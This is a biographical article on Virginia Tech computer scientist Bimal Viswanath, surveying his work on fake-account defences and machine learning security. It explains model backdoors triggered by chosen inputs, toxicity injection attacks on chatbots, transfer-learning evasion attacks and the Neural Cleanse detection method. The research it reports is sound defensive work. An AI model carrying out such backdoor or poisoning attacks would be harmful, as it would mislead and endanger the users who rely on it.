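# Bimal Viswanath: from fake accounts in social networks to machine learning security

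## Education, posts and research group

Bimal Viswanath is a computer scientist who studies how people abuse online services and machine learning systems, and how to defend against that abuse. He has worked since 2018 at Virginia Tech in Blacksburg, Virginia, where he is an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science. His early research was on fake accounts on social networks. As a postdoctoral researcher he began studying attacks that use or target machine learning models, and his own group has since worked largely on deepfakes, chatbots and other products of generative AI.

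Viswanath's Virginia Tech homepage lists three aims for the group. The first is to find out how attackers use recent models, including those that handle images as well as text, to produce harmful content or compromise systems. The second is to uncover weaknesses in the machine learning supply chain (the data, models and tools that developers take from others) and in how models are deployed. The third is to use the reasoning abilities of current AI to build better defences. Loeffler's announcement of his hiring, *Department of Computer Science welcomes Bimal Viswanath as assistant professor*, described his interests as robust machine learning in an adversarial environment and the risks of its misuse. That description covers all the current aims except the use of AI for defence.

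Four terms come up throughout his work. A Sybil identity is one of many fake accounts that a single attacker creates to gain influence in an online system. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes behaviour to get past it. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A chatbot with a backdoor might be polite until a user raises a particular topic. A deepfake is text, image, audio or video that a generative model has made or altered and that can pass as authentic.

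Viswanath's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Social Computing Systems* (2016), presented fake-account defences that make an adaptive attacker's job harder. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from his group, showed that adaptive attackers can significantly weaken several existing methods for keeping chatbots from turning toxic.

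### Education and early posts

Viswanath earned a Bachelor of Technology in computer science and engineering from Cochin University of Science and Technology, India, in 2005 and a master's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, in Chennai, in 2008. For his master's research under C. Siva Ram Murthy, he built a mathematical model of how TCP, the protocol that regulates the flow of data across the internet, behaves on optical networks that send data in bursts. His CV from about 2018 lists two papers on the subject, from 2007 and 2011.

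In 2008 he moved to Germany to begin a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), which has sites in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken. His advisers were Krishna Gummadi, who headed the institute's research group on networked systems, and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University in Boston, who had been a doctoral student at the institute. Viswanath spent a summer with Mislove at Northeastern. Viswanath's first paper from the doctorate, in 2009, was about how interaction between Facebook users changes over time. By 2010 he was publishing on Sybil identities, which became the subject of his thesis.

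Two internships at Microsoft contributed to this research. In 2010 he worked with Emre Kıcıman and Stefan Saroiu at Microsoft Research in Redmond on the privacy of people who use third-party apps inside social networks, and the three published a paper on it in 2012. Also in 2012, he interned at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore, where Saikat Guha mentored him and he studied the quality of the traffic that advertisements on social networks receive. Guha later co-authored two of the papers on which the thesis is based, and one thesis chapter includes a study of fraudulent clicks on Facebook advertisements.

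Viswanath left the institute in 2015, before he had the degree, and spent a year as a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs in Stuttgart, working on cloud computing and data analytics. In May 2016 he filed two European patent applications with Ruichuan Chen, Istemi Ekin Akkus, Ivica Rimac and Volker Hilt, one on measuring reliability in a computer network and the other on deploying an application so that it runs reliably. The five published a paper on reliable cloud deployment in 2017. Another paper that year came out of the internship of Jörg Thalheim, a TU Dresden student whom Viswanath mentored at Bell Labs. Thalheim was its first author, and it presented Sieve, a system for extracting useful information from the measurements that operators collect on distributed software.

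He defended his thesis on 28 April 2016, and Saarland University awarded him the doctorate summa cum laude. The reviewers were Gummadi, Mislove, Matteo Maffei and Mark Crovella. Short biographies often mention only MPI-SWS, where he did the research, and not the university.

### The postdoctoral years and Virginia Tech

Viswanath's postdoctoral work involved two universities and one laboratory. His CV lists him as a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from 2016 to 2018, and as an "external postdoctoral researcher" at the University of Chicago from 2017 to 2018. His homepage lists only the Santa Barbara position, with a length of about two years.

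Viswanath's posts at Santa Barbara and Chicago probably overlap because his laboratory moved between the two universities. Ben Zhao and Heather (Haitao) Zheng founded SAND Lab (Systems, Algorithms, Networks, and Data Laboratory) at Santa Barbara, and both later took professorships at Chicago. According to the University of Chicago's *New Computer Science Faculty Bring Expertise in Security, Big Data, Mobile Networking*, the lab moved with them. Zheng's University of Chicago profile lists her arrival as 2017. The university's *Ben Zhao* page narrows the date a little, with a news item on named professorships from 12 July 2017 and one on the new computer science faculty from 21 November. So the lab moved about halfway through Viswanath's time in it, and he seems to have kept his Santa Barbara post and added one at Chicago. With Zhao and Zheng he worked on machine-written fake reviews and on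 Neural Cleanse, a method for finding backdoors in models.

Virginia Tech's College of Engineering hired Viswanath as an assistant professor for the 2018–19 academic year. The university promoted him to associate professor with tenure in July 2025, and he still held that post in September 2026.

### Students

Three people have completed doctorates with Viswanath. Steve T.K. Jan, whom he advised jointly with Gang Wang, finished in 2020 and was first author of that year's study on detecting bots when real examples are scarce. Jan's page, dated March 2021, lists a visit to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and internships at Intel and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, but no job after the degree.

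Jiameng Pu (2022) was the central student of the group's first years. She came to Virginia Tech a year before Viswanath and, according to her page, spent that year in its Network Dynamics and Simulation Science Lab. She co-wrote all five papers that Viswanath published in 2020 and 2021, and was one of two lead authors of the 2023 study of deepfake text. A bibliographic index lists her dissertation as *Defending Against Misuse of Synthetic Media*. Her page mentions a summer at Facebook in 2021 and no later employer.

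Sifat Muhammad Abdullah defended in November 2025. Abdullah was first author of the 2024 study of deepfake image detection and co-wrote most of the group's other recent papers. In 2025 Abdullah interned at Hewlett Packard Labs, working on systems that combine several language models, and had not announced a permanent post.

Neal Mangaokar, an undergraduate who graduated in 2020, is the clearest example of a group member going on to further research. Mangaokar co-wrote four papers with Viswanath, as first author of one on tampering with medical images and co-lead of another on deepfake videos, then began a doctorate at the University of Michigan, with the defence scheduled for 20 May 2025. The abstract of the dissertation, *Evaluating and Designing Defenses against Input Perturbation Attacks on Black-Box Machine-Learning Models* (Mangaokar, 2025), starts from the failure of earlier defences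 against adaptive adversaries, which was also the theme of the Virginia Tech group's work.

Several master's students also published. Ahmadreza Azizi (2020) was first author on T-Miner, a defence against backdoors in text classifiers, and Connor Weeks (2023) co-led the study of toxicity in chatbots. Tianrui Hu (2020, co-advised by Gang Wang) and Nicholas Kong (2024) each co-wrote one paper with Viswanath. Among the undergraduates, Lauren Kelly and Kavya Sundaram worked on deepfake videos, and Abdullah Rehman worked on deepfake text.

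The group currently has one doctoral student, Xavier Pleimling, who joined in autumn 2024 and works on the security of the data and models in AI systems. He and Abdullah share first authorship of a 2026 paper on defeating image protection, the faint changes added to pictures to keep them from being misused with AI. Two master's students, Cameron Mraz and Brianna Detter, and an undergraduate, Rudra Patel, joined in autumn 2025. This list may be some months old, since in September 2026 the homepage still described papers for June 2026 as forthcoming.

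Some people who write papers with the group are not Viswanath's students. Aravind Cheruvu has co-authored four of its papers and taken courses that match three of Viswanath's, but names Danfeng Yao as adviser. Shravya Kanchi, another frequent co-author, does not appear among Viswanath's current or former students. Zain Sarwar, who led the deepfake text study with Pu, does not appear there either, although Virginia Tech's *Computer science researchers lead the defense against the dark side of tech* (2023) included Sarwar in Viswanath's team.

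### Collaborators

Viswanath's longest-running active collaboration, with Mainack Mondal, began in Germany. Mondal was a doctoral student in Gummadi's group, and Viswanath's CV lists him among the five doctoral students Viswanath had mentored by 2018. The two published three papers together in 2012, another in 2014, and the image protection paper in 2026.

| Collaborator | Joint work with Viswanath |
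|---|---|
| Mainack Mondal | Defences against Sybil identities and against mass copying of profiles (2012); how people choose who sees their posts (2014); defeating image protection (2026) |
| Gang Wang | What happens to passwords after phishing (2019); bot detection (2020) |
| Chandan K. Reddy | Attacks on medical images and detection of deepfake images (2020); backdoors in text classifiers (2021) |
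| Mobin Javed | Deepfake videos and backdoors in text classifiers (2021); deepfake text (2023) |
| Danfeng (Daphne) Yao | Toxicity in chatbots (2023, 2026); the 2023 federal award |
| Murtuza Jadliwala | Deepfake images (2024); package hallucination (2025); toxicity in chatbots and image protection (2026) |
| Peng Gao | Deepfake images (2024); image protection (2026) |

The collaboration with Jadliwala has brought the most recognition. Their paper on package hallucination, in which a code-writing model recommends a software package that does not exist, won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security in 2025. None of Viswanath's students is among its authors. Joseph Spracklen was first author and Jadliwala was last, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher, so the award reflects the collaboration more than the group in Blacksburg.

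At SAND Lab, Viswanath mentored Bolun Wang, a doctoral student and the first author of Neural Cleanse. Wang later co-authored two of the new group's deepfake papers.

### Funding

Viswanath's funders are the National Science Foundation (NSF); the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative (CCI), Virginia's state network for cybersecurity research; and 4-VA, a partnership of Virginia's public universities. The NSF gave the two largest awards with known amounts, $600,000 each.

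The February 2023 award, with Yao, was for work on toxic language in chatbots. Virginia Tech (2023) described plans to measure how much toxicity chatbots absorb by accident from their training data, to build models that search a chatbot for the queries that set off a backdoor, and to design a filter that does not depend on one kind of toxic language. One idea for the filter was to ignore particular words and look for abrupt changes of topic or tone. A reply unrelated to the earlier conversation would then count for less in training. The NSF supported the study by Weeks and colleagues.

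The 2025 award runs for two years from October of that year, and Viswanath leads it with Atul Prakash of the University of Michigan and Shirin Nilizadeh of the University of Texas at Arlington. Programs that learn to recognise phishing or ransomware need many examples, but companies and researchers often have only small or biased collections. The team wants to use generative AI to produce realistic artificial examples and train existing tools on them, without changing their design. The 2020 study with Jan had already used a neural network to make up for scarce data on bots. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks* (Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), which all three grant leaders co-wrote, took up the same problem a month before Viswanath announced the money. The change in his outlook was therefore less sudden than Virginia Tech's *New grant supports study of AI’s role in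 protecting cybersecurity systems* (2025) suggested when it contrasted the project with his years of warning about AI.

The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative (CCI) has funded at least two projects that Viswanath leads. In one, described in CCI's *Securing Interactions with AI-Based Question-Answering Dialog Systems*, he and Megan Duncan of Virginia Tech's School of Communication set out to study how truthful and how toxic question-answering systems are when they rely only on what a language model learned in training. In the other, he returned to fake accounts. He proposed, with Yixin Sun and Lanfei Shi of the University of Virginia, to study accounts that a language model operates and that imitate a real person's habits. CCI's *Defending Against Malicious LLM-Driven Agents Utilized for Online Abuse* describes how the researchers would give a model part of a real user's activity record, have it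 forecast the rest, and use the imperfections in the forecast to tell artificial behaviour from real. Such a detector would not need to wait for an account to do something malicious.

### Teaching, awards and service

Viswanath's courses have followed his research. He taught a seminar on social computing systems at Saarland University in 2013, as a doctoral student. At Virginia Tech, he first taught a course on security analytics and, each autumn from 2018 to 2020, one on network architecture and programming. He later taught graduate courses on defending against adversaries who use machine learning (2022), on the security risks of generative AI (2023) and on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems (2024). He has also taught the capstone course in secure computing three times. Discussing the 2025 grant, he said he wanted students to see "not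 just the problems AI creates, but the opportunities it opens".

Viswanath's 2014 study with Mondal of how people choose who sees their posts also received a Distinguished Paper Award at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security. His 2015 paper on detecting when fake accounts have tampered with ratings and similar crowdsourced results won best paper at the ACM Conference on Online Social Networks. He also has an honourable mention from AI2000, which ranked him among the 100 most cited scholars in computer networking for 2009 to 2019. That period covers the Sybil papers and ends in the year Neural Cleanse appeared, so the ranking mostly reflects work he did before he had a group.

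He has reviewed papers for the main security conferences, including CCS every year from 2021 to 2024 and USENIX Security in four years between 2020 and 2025. He and Franziska Boenisch co-chaired the machine learning and security track for AsiaCCS 2026. In August 2023, the Bipartisan Virginia Technology and Innovation Caucus, a group of state legislators, invited him to join an initiative on the opportunities and risks of using AI in government decisions.

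## Doctoral research on fake accounts at the Max Planck Institute

Most social networks and review sites ask a new user for little more than a name and an email address. Viswanath attributed much of the abuse on these sites to such weak identities, which take almost no effort to create and which no authority has verified. Some attackers create fake (Sybil) identities, while others hijack real people's accounts, for instance with a malicious browser extension. Real users also collude, following or promoting one another to look more popular. Fraudulent likes and followers were for sale, at about $27 for 1,000 Facebook likes and about $5 for 1,000 Twitter followers.

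Asking for passports at sign-up would stop many fake accounts, but it would also put off new users and worry them about privacy, and a verified user could still misbehave. Viswanath therefore looked for defences that a site could add without changing its sign-up process. He wanted them to be robust enough that getting round them would take more effort than most attackers could justify economically, and practical enough that a site could adopt them at little cost and without a redesign.

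### Sybil detection and its limits

By 2010 researchers had proposed several Sybil detection methods, which used the structure of a social network to label accounts as fake or real. All of them assumed that an attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but cannot persuade many honest users to befriend them. Only a few links should therefore join the fake accounts to everyone else.

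SybilGuard and SybilLimit look for this bottleneck with random walks, which start at one account and repeatedly move to a random friend. A walk that starts among honest users rarely reaches the fakes, so a trusted account accepts another account if their walks meet. SybilInfer uses Bayesian inference on such walks to estimate the probability that each account is honest. SumUp, a system for online voting, counts votes freely from an area around a trusted vote collector and limits how many can arrive from outside it. The designers had tested these methods on different networks and against different attacks, so it was unclear which was best or why any of them worked.

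For a paper at the SIGCOMM networking conference in 2010, Viswanath, Ansley Post, Gummadi and Mislove analysed the four methods. Changing a method's settings made the set of suspected fakes grow or shrink, but accounts always joined or left it in the same order. In effect, each method therefore ranks accounts by how well they connect to the trusted one, then applies a cut-off. On an artificial network of two communities of 256 accounts each, the rankings agreed most closely at position 256, because every method had put the trusted account's own community first. Within that community and beyond it, the methods' orderings had little in common. The researchers found the same pattern in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students at Rice University and in a network of 14,845 astrophysicists who had written papers together.

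If the methods were finding communities, an ordinary community detection algorithm should do the same job. The researchers tried one by Mislove, which starts from the trusted account and keeps adding whichever neighbour gives the group the lowest conductance, roughly the number of links leaving the group relative to the number inside it. The algorithm did about as well as the purpose-built methods. Its results were also steadier than SumUp's on three networks that included 446,181 YouTube users.

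This explanation implied that detection would fail in networks divided into tight communities. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a method ranks a random honest account above a random fake one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They rewired an artificial network of 512 honest accounts, step by step, until it had split into two tight communities, and attached 256 fakes to each version with 40 links. Accuracy fell close to 0.5 because honest accounts in one community were as remote from a trusted account in the other as the fakes were.

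The researchers then attached simulated fake accounts to eight real networks from Facebook, email, scientific collaboration and other sources. The more strongly a network divided into communities, the worse the methods did, with a correlation of −0.81. Eight networks is a small sample, but the experiment on artificial networks changed only the community structure, so the cause is fairly clear.

The methods also failed when the attacker could choose which honest accounts to target. Earlier tests had placed the links between fake and honest accounts at random. Viswanath and his co-authors kept the number of links the same but let the attacker place them among the accounts closest to the trusted one. On the Facebook graduate network, accuracy dropped well below 0.5, so the methods were admitting fakes and blocking honest users.

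Alvisi, Clement and colleagues published a friendly reply in 2013, *SoK*, a survey of these defences. Allen Clement worked at MPI-SWS and had already written with Viswanath, who supplied code for the experiments. The group agreed that honest users form loosely connected communities, but warned against using an arbitrary off-the-shelf community detection algorithm. They designed an attack on Mislove's algorithm that needs only two links to a single honest user. The fake accounts form a chain behind those links, each joined to the two before it and the two after it. The next fake is then always the best account to add, so the algorithm admits them all.

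Alvisi and colleagues wanted to base the defence on the theory of random walks instead. A random walk soon reaches a random point in a network without bottlenecks, but a bottleneck (low conductance) slows it down. In their preferred algorithm, the walk keeps jumping back to the trusted account, so it spends most of its time in the surrounding community. The algorithm ranks accounts by how often the walk visits them, divided by their number of links, so that a fake account cannot rise merely by having many friends. They proved that if a community is tightly connected and has few links to the outside, a walk starting from almost any member will produce a ranking whose top consists almost entirely of fellow members.

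That guarantee covers only one community, not the whole network. Alvisi and colleagues therefore proposed giving each honest user a white list of trustworthy accounts, as long as the user needs, instead of trying to classify everybody. This more limited goal suits some uses better than others. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues had pointed out in 2012, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, that email and eBay would be far less useful if people could deal only with members of their own community.

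Even the limited goal depends on the attacker behaving as expected. On the social network RenRen, fake accounts had each befriended many honest users instead of clustering together. When Alvisi and colleagues simulated this on Facebook data, all five methods they tested did worse than chance. Scores ranged from 0.34 for Mislove's algorithm to 0.49 for Gatekeeper, and the method they favored scored 0.37.

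They concluded that sites need defence in depth, with simple checks applied before sophisticated ones. Researchers studying RenRen had caught more than 98% of fakes, with under 0.5% false positives, by looking for accounts whose friend requests mostly failed and whose friends rarely knew each other. An attacker can evade those checks by having the fakes befriend each other, but that produces the kind of cluster the network methods are good at finding.

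### Sybil tolerance and Canal

Viswanath responded to the failures of detection with Sybil tolerance, which limits what an attacker gains from extra accounts without deciding which accounts are fake. In 2012, he and his colleagues admitted that earlier analyses, "including our own", had lumped detection and tolerance together. Tolerance still assumes that an attacker can befriend only a limited number of honest users. It also requires data on interactions between users, such as messages or purchases, though it does not require honest users to form one tight community.

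Several such systems already existed. Ostra limited spam, Bazaar limited fraud in online marketplaces, and SumUp, which can also be used for detection, limited false votes. Viswanath showed that all three work as credit networks, an idea from electronic commerce. Each link between two users carries some credit. Before one user can interact with another, the system must find one or more paths between them with enough credit. It then deducts the credit used from the links along the way. Sending a message in Ostra uses one credit, which the sender gets back unless the recipient marks the message as spam.

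Suppose an attacker's accounts have only two links to honest users, one carrying 3 credits and the other 2. The attacker can spend at most 5 credits, however many accounts there are. New accounts can extend each other unlimited credit, but every payment to an honest user has to cross one of those two links. In Ostra, the attacker could send five spam messages before the credit ran out.

Mistakes also do less harm under Sybil tolerance. If a detection system wrongly clears a spammer, the spammer can send without limit, and if it wrongly flags an honest user with few friends, it shuts that person out. With tolerance, the spammer soon runs out of credit, and the honest user is at worst limited to fewer messages.

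However, designers have to tailor the credit rules to each service. Honest people who send much more than they receive can also run out of credit. An attacker who befriends many honest users, as happened on RenRen, would collect more credit with every link. To guard against this, Viswanath proposed that someone who sends a friend request should extend credit to the person who accepts it and get none in return.

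Speed was a more immediate obstacle. To find out exactly how much credit connects two users, a system has to solve a maximum flow problem, and the answer changes with every payment. On a network of 234 million links from the site Orkut, one calculation took 220 seconds on average. Viswanath knew of no real site that had deployed any of these systems.

Canal, which he built with Mondal, Gummadi, Mislove and Post and presented in 2012, gives a fast approximate answer. It picks random accounts as landmarks and computes paths from every account to nearby landmarks in advance. To connect a buyer and a seller, Canal joins their paths at a shared landmark and removes any detours. It keeps choosing new landmarks and recalculating the paths, leaving out links that have no credit left. On each of the five networks tested, including Orkut, Canal took less than a millisecond to answer 95% of requests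 to pay one credit.

Canal can miss a path that exists, but it never finds credit that does not. Its errors therefore cannot help an attacker, though they can block an honest user. Viswanath measured how often Canal found enough credit for a transaction when the original system had done so:

| System | Test data | Agreement with the original | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazaar | 90 days of trading in five categories on eBay's UK site | 94.2% to 97.6%, depending on the category | 785 to 2,329 times |
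| Ostra | A YouTube network with simulated messages | Over 99% | 186 times |

These figures measure how closely Canal reproduces the original systems' decisions, not how much fraud or spam those systems stop. Viswanath considered the errors rare. That seems fair for Ostra, but in Bazaar's clothing category Canal would have refused nearly 6% of the sales that the original approved, which is a lot for a marketplace to lose.

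### Finding abuse in an account's history

Many sites have no social network, or have one in which friendship means little. For these sites, Viswanath studied accounts' past behaviour. Researchers already trained classifiers on examples of known abuse, but an attacker can evade such a classifier by changing tactics. In a 2014 study, he and his co-authors instead modelled normal behaviour and treated large departures from it as suspect.

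They collected the public likes of 13,991 randomly chosen Facebook users over 26 months. For each user they recorded the number of likes per day, the number in each of Facebook's 224 page categories, and how varied each day's likes were. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large set of measurements. About five patterns were enough to describe normal behaviour on Facebook.

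If x is the list of numbers describing a user, and the columns of a matrix P hold the main patterns, then PPᵀx is the part of the user's behaviour that those patterns can reproduce. The detector flags the user if the squared length of the remainder, x − PPᵀx, exceeds a threshold. Nobody has to label accounts in advance, as long as most users in the sample are normal. The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 3% of the random sample, close to Facebook's own estimate of the share of its accounts that were undesirable.

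To test the detector, they needed accounts they knew were misbehaving, so they bought likes from black-market services and joined networks whose members trade likes. They also analysed a piece of browser malware and looked for users who appeared to have carried out its commands. The detector caught 66% of the misbehaving accounts, and those it caught were responsible for 94% of the group's likes. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of normal users. Flagging everyone who liked too many pages in a day caught 26% of the misbehaving accounts at the same false-positive rate.

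The detection rate varied widely by type of account, however. The detector caught 91% of black-market accounts, but only 29% of colluding accounts and 16% of hijacked ones, whose owners' normal activity conceals the abuse. It did better on the most active of these. The false-positive rate is also less certain than it looks, because the normal users in the test were members of two computing conferences' Facebook groups and friends of the researchers.

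The researchers also simulated attackers who adapt by cutting back their accounts' likes until the accounts escape detection. The typical misbehaving account had to give up about two-thirds of its activity. An attacker could still operate, but would need many more accounts to produce the same number of likes.

The team also used the detector to study click-spam, meaning clicks on advertisements by people or programs with no interest in them. They paid Facebook to advertise ten pages of their own and could test 2,767 of the users who liked them. The detector flagged 1,867 of these users, or 67%. The share ranged from 39% for an advertisement shown in Britain to 88% for one shown in India, the United States and Britain. By June 2014, Facebook's own systems had removed 1,730 of the 3,517 likes whose owners the team could identify, which is good independent support for the finding.

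In a separate experiment, an advertisement with no content drew 301 paid clicks, while a real one that ran at about the same time drew 334. It remained unclear why anyone would click in this way, but one possibility was that accounts for hire liked advertised pages to disguise their paid work.

A detector of this kind has little evidence when an account has hardly done anything. Many honest people barely use their accounts, so an attacker can stockpile little-used accounts that look just like theirs. Stamper, which Viswanath and his co-authors published in 2015, evaluates the accounts behind a rating or a follower count as a group instead of one by one. It is normal for a restaurant to have a few reviewers without friends or a track record, but suspicious if nearly all its reviewers are like that.

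Stamper compares the distribution of a reputation measure, such as the number of friends, in the crowd with its distribution in crowds believed to be honest. It calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, and flags the crowd if this divergence is extreme compared with those of other crowds on the site.

The researchers tested Stamper on 3,579 San Francisco businesses with more than 100 Yelp reviews each and judged the results against Yelp's own filter for suspicious reviews. Stamper flagged 72 of the 74 businesses for which Yelp had filtered out more than half the reviews, and 3 of the 54 for which Yelp had filtered out none. The researchers had used those same 54 businesses to model an honest crowd, so Stamper might well have raised more false alarms on other businesses.

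An attacker who knows about Stamper can buy friends and followers for the fake accounts, so Stamper also compares when members of the crowd joined the site. On Twitter, the researchers examined 69,409 accounts with more than 1,000 followers, comparing their followers with those of verified accounts. They flagged 620 followings as suspicious by reputation alone and 1,129 by join date, with only 49 in common. They checked 50 of those flagged by join date and found that in 33, a large block of followers had joined Twitter within a single day or week.

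Join dates are hard to fake because the site records them, so a Twitter account opened today cannot have a 2006 join date. To get old accounts, an attacker would need to open them on every promising new site without knowing which would succeed, or open them on a popular site now and maintain them convincingly for years. Early accounts are also rarely fake. Twitter had suspended only 0.036% of those from its first two years, but up to 40% of those created on some later days. If a site suspends an old fake account, the attacker cannot replace it with a new one of the same age.

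Prices on eight black-market services fitted this reasoning. A new Facebook account cost $0.51, a four-year-old one $15, and one with 5,000 real, active friends $150. Viswanath acknowledged that this was not a rigorous proof. Attackers can also avoid faking a history by hijacking a real account, which already has a genuine join date and real friends. Stamper detected some abuse by real people, including popular Twitter users who traded follows, but Viswanath did not claim that it was robust against attacks without Sybil identities.

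## Postdoctoral research with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, and the turn to machine learning security

Viswanath told the news site TechXplore in 2022 that security research before 2016 had "assumed an algorithmically weak attacker", and he made the same point to Virginia Tech a year later. In those years, people who ran fake-review or disinformation campaigns paid workers to write from standard scripts. The resulting texts were similar and tended to appear at the same time and from the same places, so algorithms could easily spot them. His description slightly understates his own thesis, which had tested defences against adaptive attackers, though none of those attackers had software that could write. In the fake-review study he published with Zhao and Zheng in 2017, the attacker had such software.

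### Machine-written restaurant reviews

Crowdturfing means paying many people to post fake reviews or other content that looks spontaneous. An extra star on Yelp can raise a restaurant's revenue by 5–9%, but workers cost money. Sellers on one forum asked an average of $19.60 per Yelp review.

In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with a recurrent neural network, which reads text in sequence and keeps a memory of what came before. They trained it for about three days on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews from Yelp. It learned to write reviews by predicting one character at a time. A setting called temperature controlled how varied the text was. At low temperatures the network repeated that the food and service were great, and at high ones it wrote livelier reviews with more mistakes. A second program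 then swapped the food words for ones that suited the restaurant being reviewed.

Existing detectors did badly. The researchers trained a classifier on 77 linguistic features, such as sentence length and the share of positive words, using reviews that Yelp's filter had removed or kept. At the temperature where it did worst, the classifier caught 58% of the machine-written reviews, but only 18% of the reviews it flagged were machine-written, compared with about 12% if it had flagged reviews at random. A plagiarism checker set to pass 95% of real reviews also passed 96% of the machine-written ones.

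For the human study, the team ran 600 surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In each survey, a worker read 20 reviews of one restaurant, up to five of them written by the network, and marked the ones that seemed fake. At the most deceptive temperature, workers caught only 16% of the machine-written reviews, and about 60% of the reviews they marked as fake were real. Repetition made the network's reviews easier to spot than bad spelling did. In a second round, workers also rated the usefulness of the reviews they had accepted as real, from 1 to 5. The machine-written ones averaged 3.15 and the real ones 3.28.

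These tests covered only the text. A site also has a reviewer's history and internet address, and a check on join dates like Stamper's should work just as well for machine-written reviews. Still, Yao and colleagues pointed out that the same technique could generate convincing posts and messages for Sybil identities.

Their proposed defence relies on the network's limited memory. A network of fixed size cannot retain everything in 304 million characters of human writing, so its output differs statistically from real reviews at the character level, even where the vocabulary and grammar match. The defender trains one network on known machine-written reviews and another on real ones, then compares how well they predict each character of a suspect review. If the first network predicts the review better on average, the defender treats it as fake. With 240,000 training reviews, precision and recall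 were both above 97%. With 2,000, the F-score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80.

An attacker could respond by training a larger network. Doubling the size of the main network lowered the detector's score by only 2.7% and raised the attacker's training time by 435%, so the researchers expected evasion to be too expensive for most attackers. That argument held only while attackers had to train their own models. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) described a simpler attack, which uses a whole real review as the starting point for many fakes and discards those with the wrong sentiment. By 2023 Viswanath was warning that anyone could download a large pre-trained model for free, and his own group was working on detecting deepfake text.

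### How a public model exposes the models built on it

Freely available models also create a risk for the honest developers who use them. After a 2017 study of commercial machine learning services, the lab examined transfer learning, in which developers build a new model by further training an existing one, often leaving most of its layers unchanged. This takes much less data than training a model from scratch. In one test, a model built on a public face recognition system learned to recognize 65 new faces from ten pictures of each, with 93% accuracy, while a model of the same design trained from scratch did little better than guessing.

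In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker can fool such a model without seeing inside it. Suppose a company copies the first 15 layers of a public 16-layer model and trains only the last one. The last layer receives only the output of layer 15. If an attacker alters a photograph of one person so that layer 15 produces the same output as it does for a photograph of another, the last layer cannot tell the two apart, however it was trained.

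In the paper's notation, T_K(x) is the output of layer K of the public model for an image x. The attacker searches for an altered image x′ that minimises the distance between T_K(x′) and T_K(x_t), where x_t is a picture of the person to be imitated. The difference between x′ and the original image must also stay below a limit P. The researchers measured this difference with a formula designed to match human perception, and set P low enough that they could not see the changes themselves.

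They measured how often the attack produced one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) and how often it produced any wrong answer at all:

| Task | Layers left unchanged | Targeted attack | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | None | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The tasks differ in more than the number of copied layers. The iris model, for instance, was so sensitive to noise that almost any alteration disrupted it. Attacking different layers of the same model therefore gives better evidence. On traffic signs, the attack worked best at layer 10, the last copied layer.

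An attacker also has to know which public model the company used. The team could work this out with a few specially made test images if the company had retrained only the last layer. They then built models by following tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and PyTorch, and targeted attacks on these succeeded 96.5%, 99.4% and 88.0% of the time. Microsoft's tutorial retrained every layer by default, so for that test the team switched to retraining only the last layer, which is riskier. Attacks on a PyTorch model still succeeded 87.4% of the time after every layer was retrained, probably because the training was too brief and gentle to change the copied layers much.

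Retraining more layers can also ruin a model when data is scarce. Wang and colleagues preferred a defence that retrains the whole model while requiring its internal values at layer K to differ from the public model's by at least a set amount. On faces, this cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.9% and lowered the model's accuracy from 98.6% to 95.7%. The defence also hid which public model the company had used. Training took about two hours instead of a few minutes.

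The defence was much less effective against attackers who only needed the model to give some wrong answer, and they still succeeded 91% of the time on faces. It therefore suits a face recognition login, where the main danger is impersonation, better than a self-driving car, where any misread sign could cause an accident.

### Neural Cleanse

In the transfer-learning study, nobody had tampered with the public model. But a dishonest supplier could sell or give away a model containing a backdoor. Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor, because the tester does not know its trigger. The few defences researchers had evaluated by then assumed that the user already knew the model was infected. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) set out to detect the backdoor, reconstruct its trigger and remove the backdoor.

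Their idea was that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a model to classify every other traffic sign as "yield" normally takes large changes to the images. If adding a small white square has the same effect, that suggests a backdoor.

For each label y, Neural Cleanse looks for one small patch that makes the model give that label to every image. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which holds a number for each pixel between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it completely). Adding the patch to an image x gives

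x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Using a set of clean images, the method then searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's answer, ℓ is a penalty for answers other than y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours small patches. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

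Once every label has a mask, the method checks whether any mask is abnormally small. It finds the median mask size and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the mask sizes from that median. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. The method flags any label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2.

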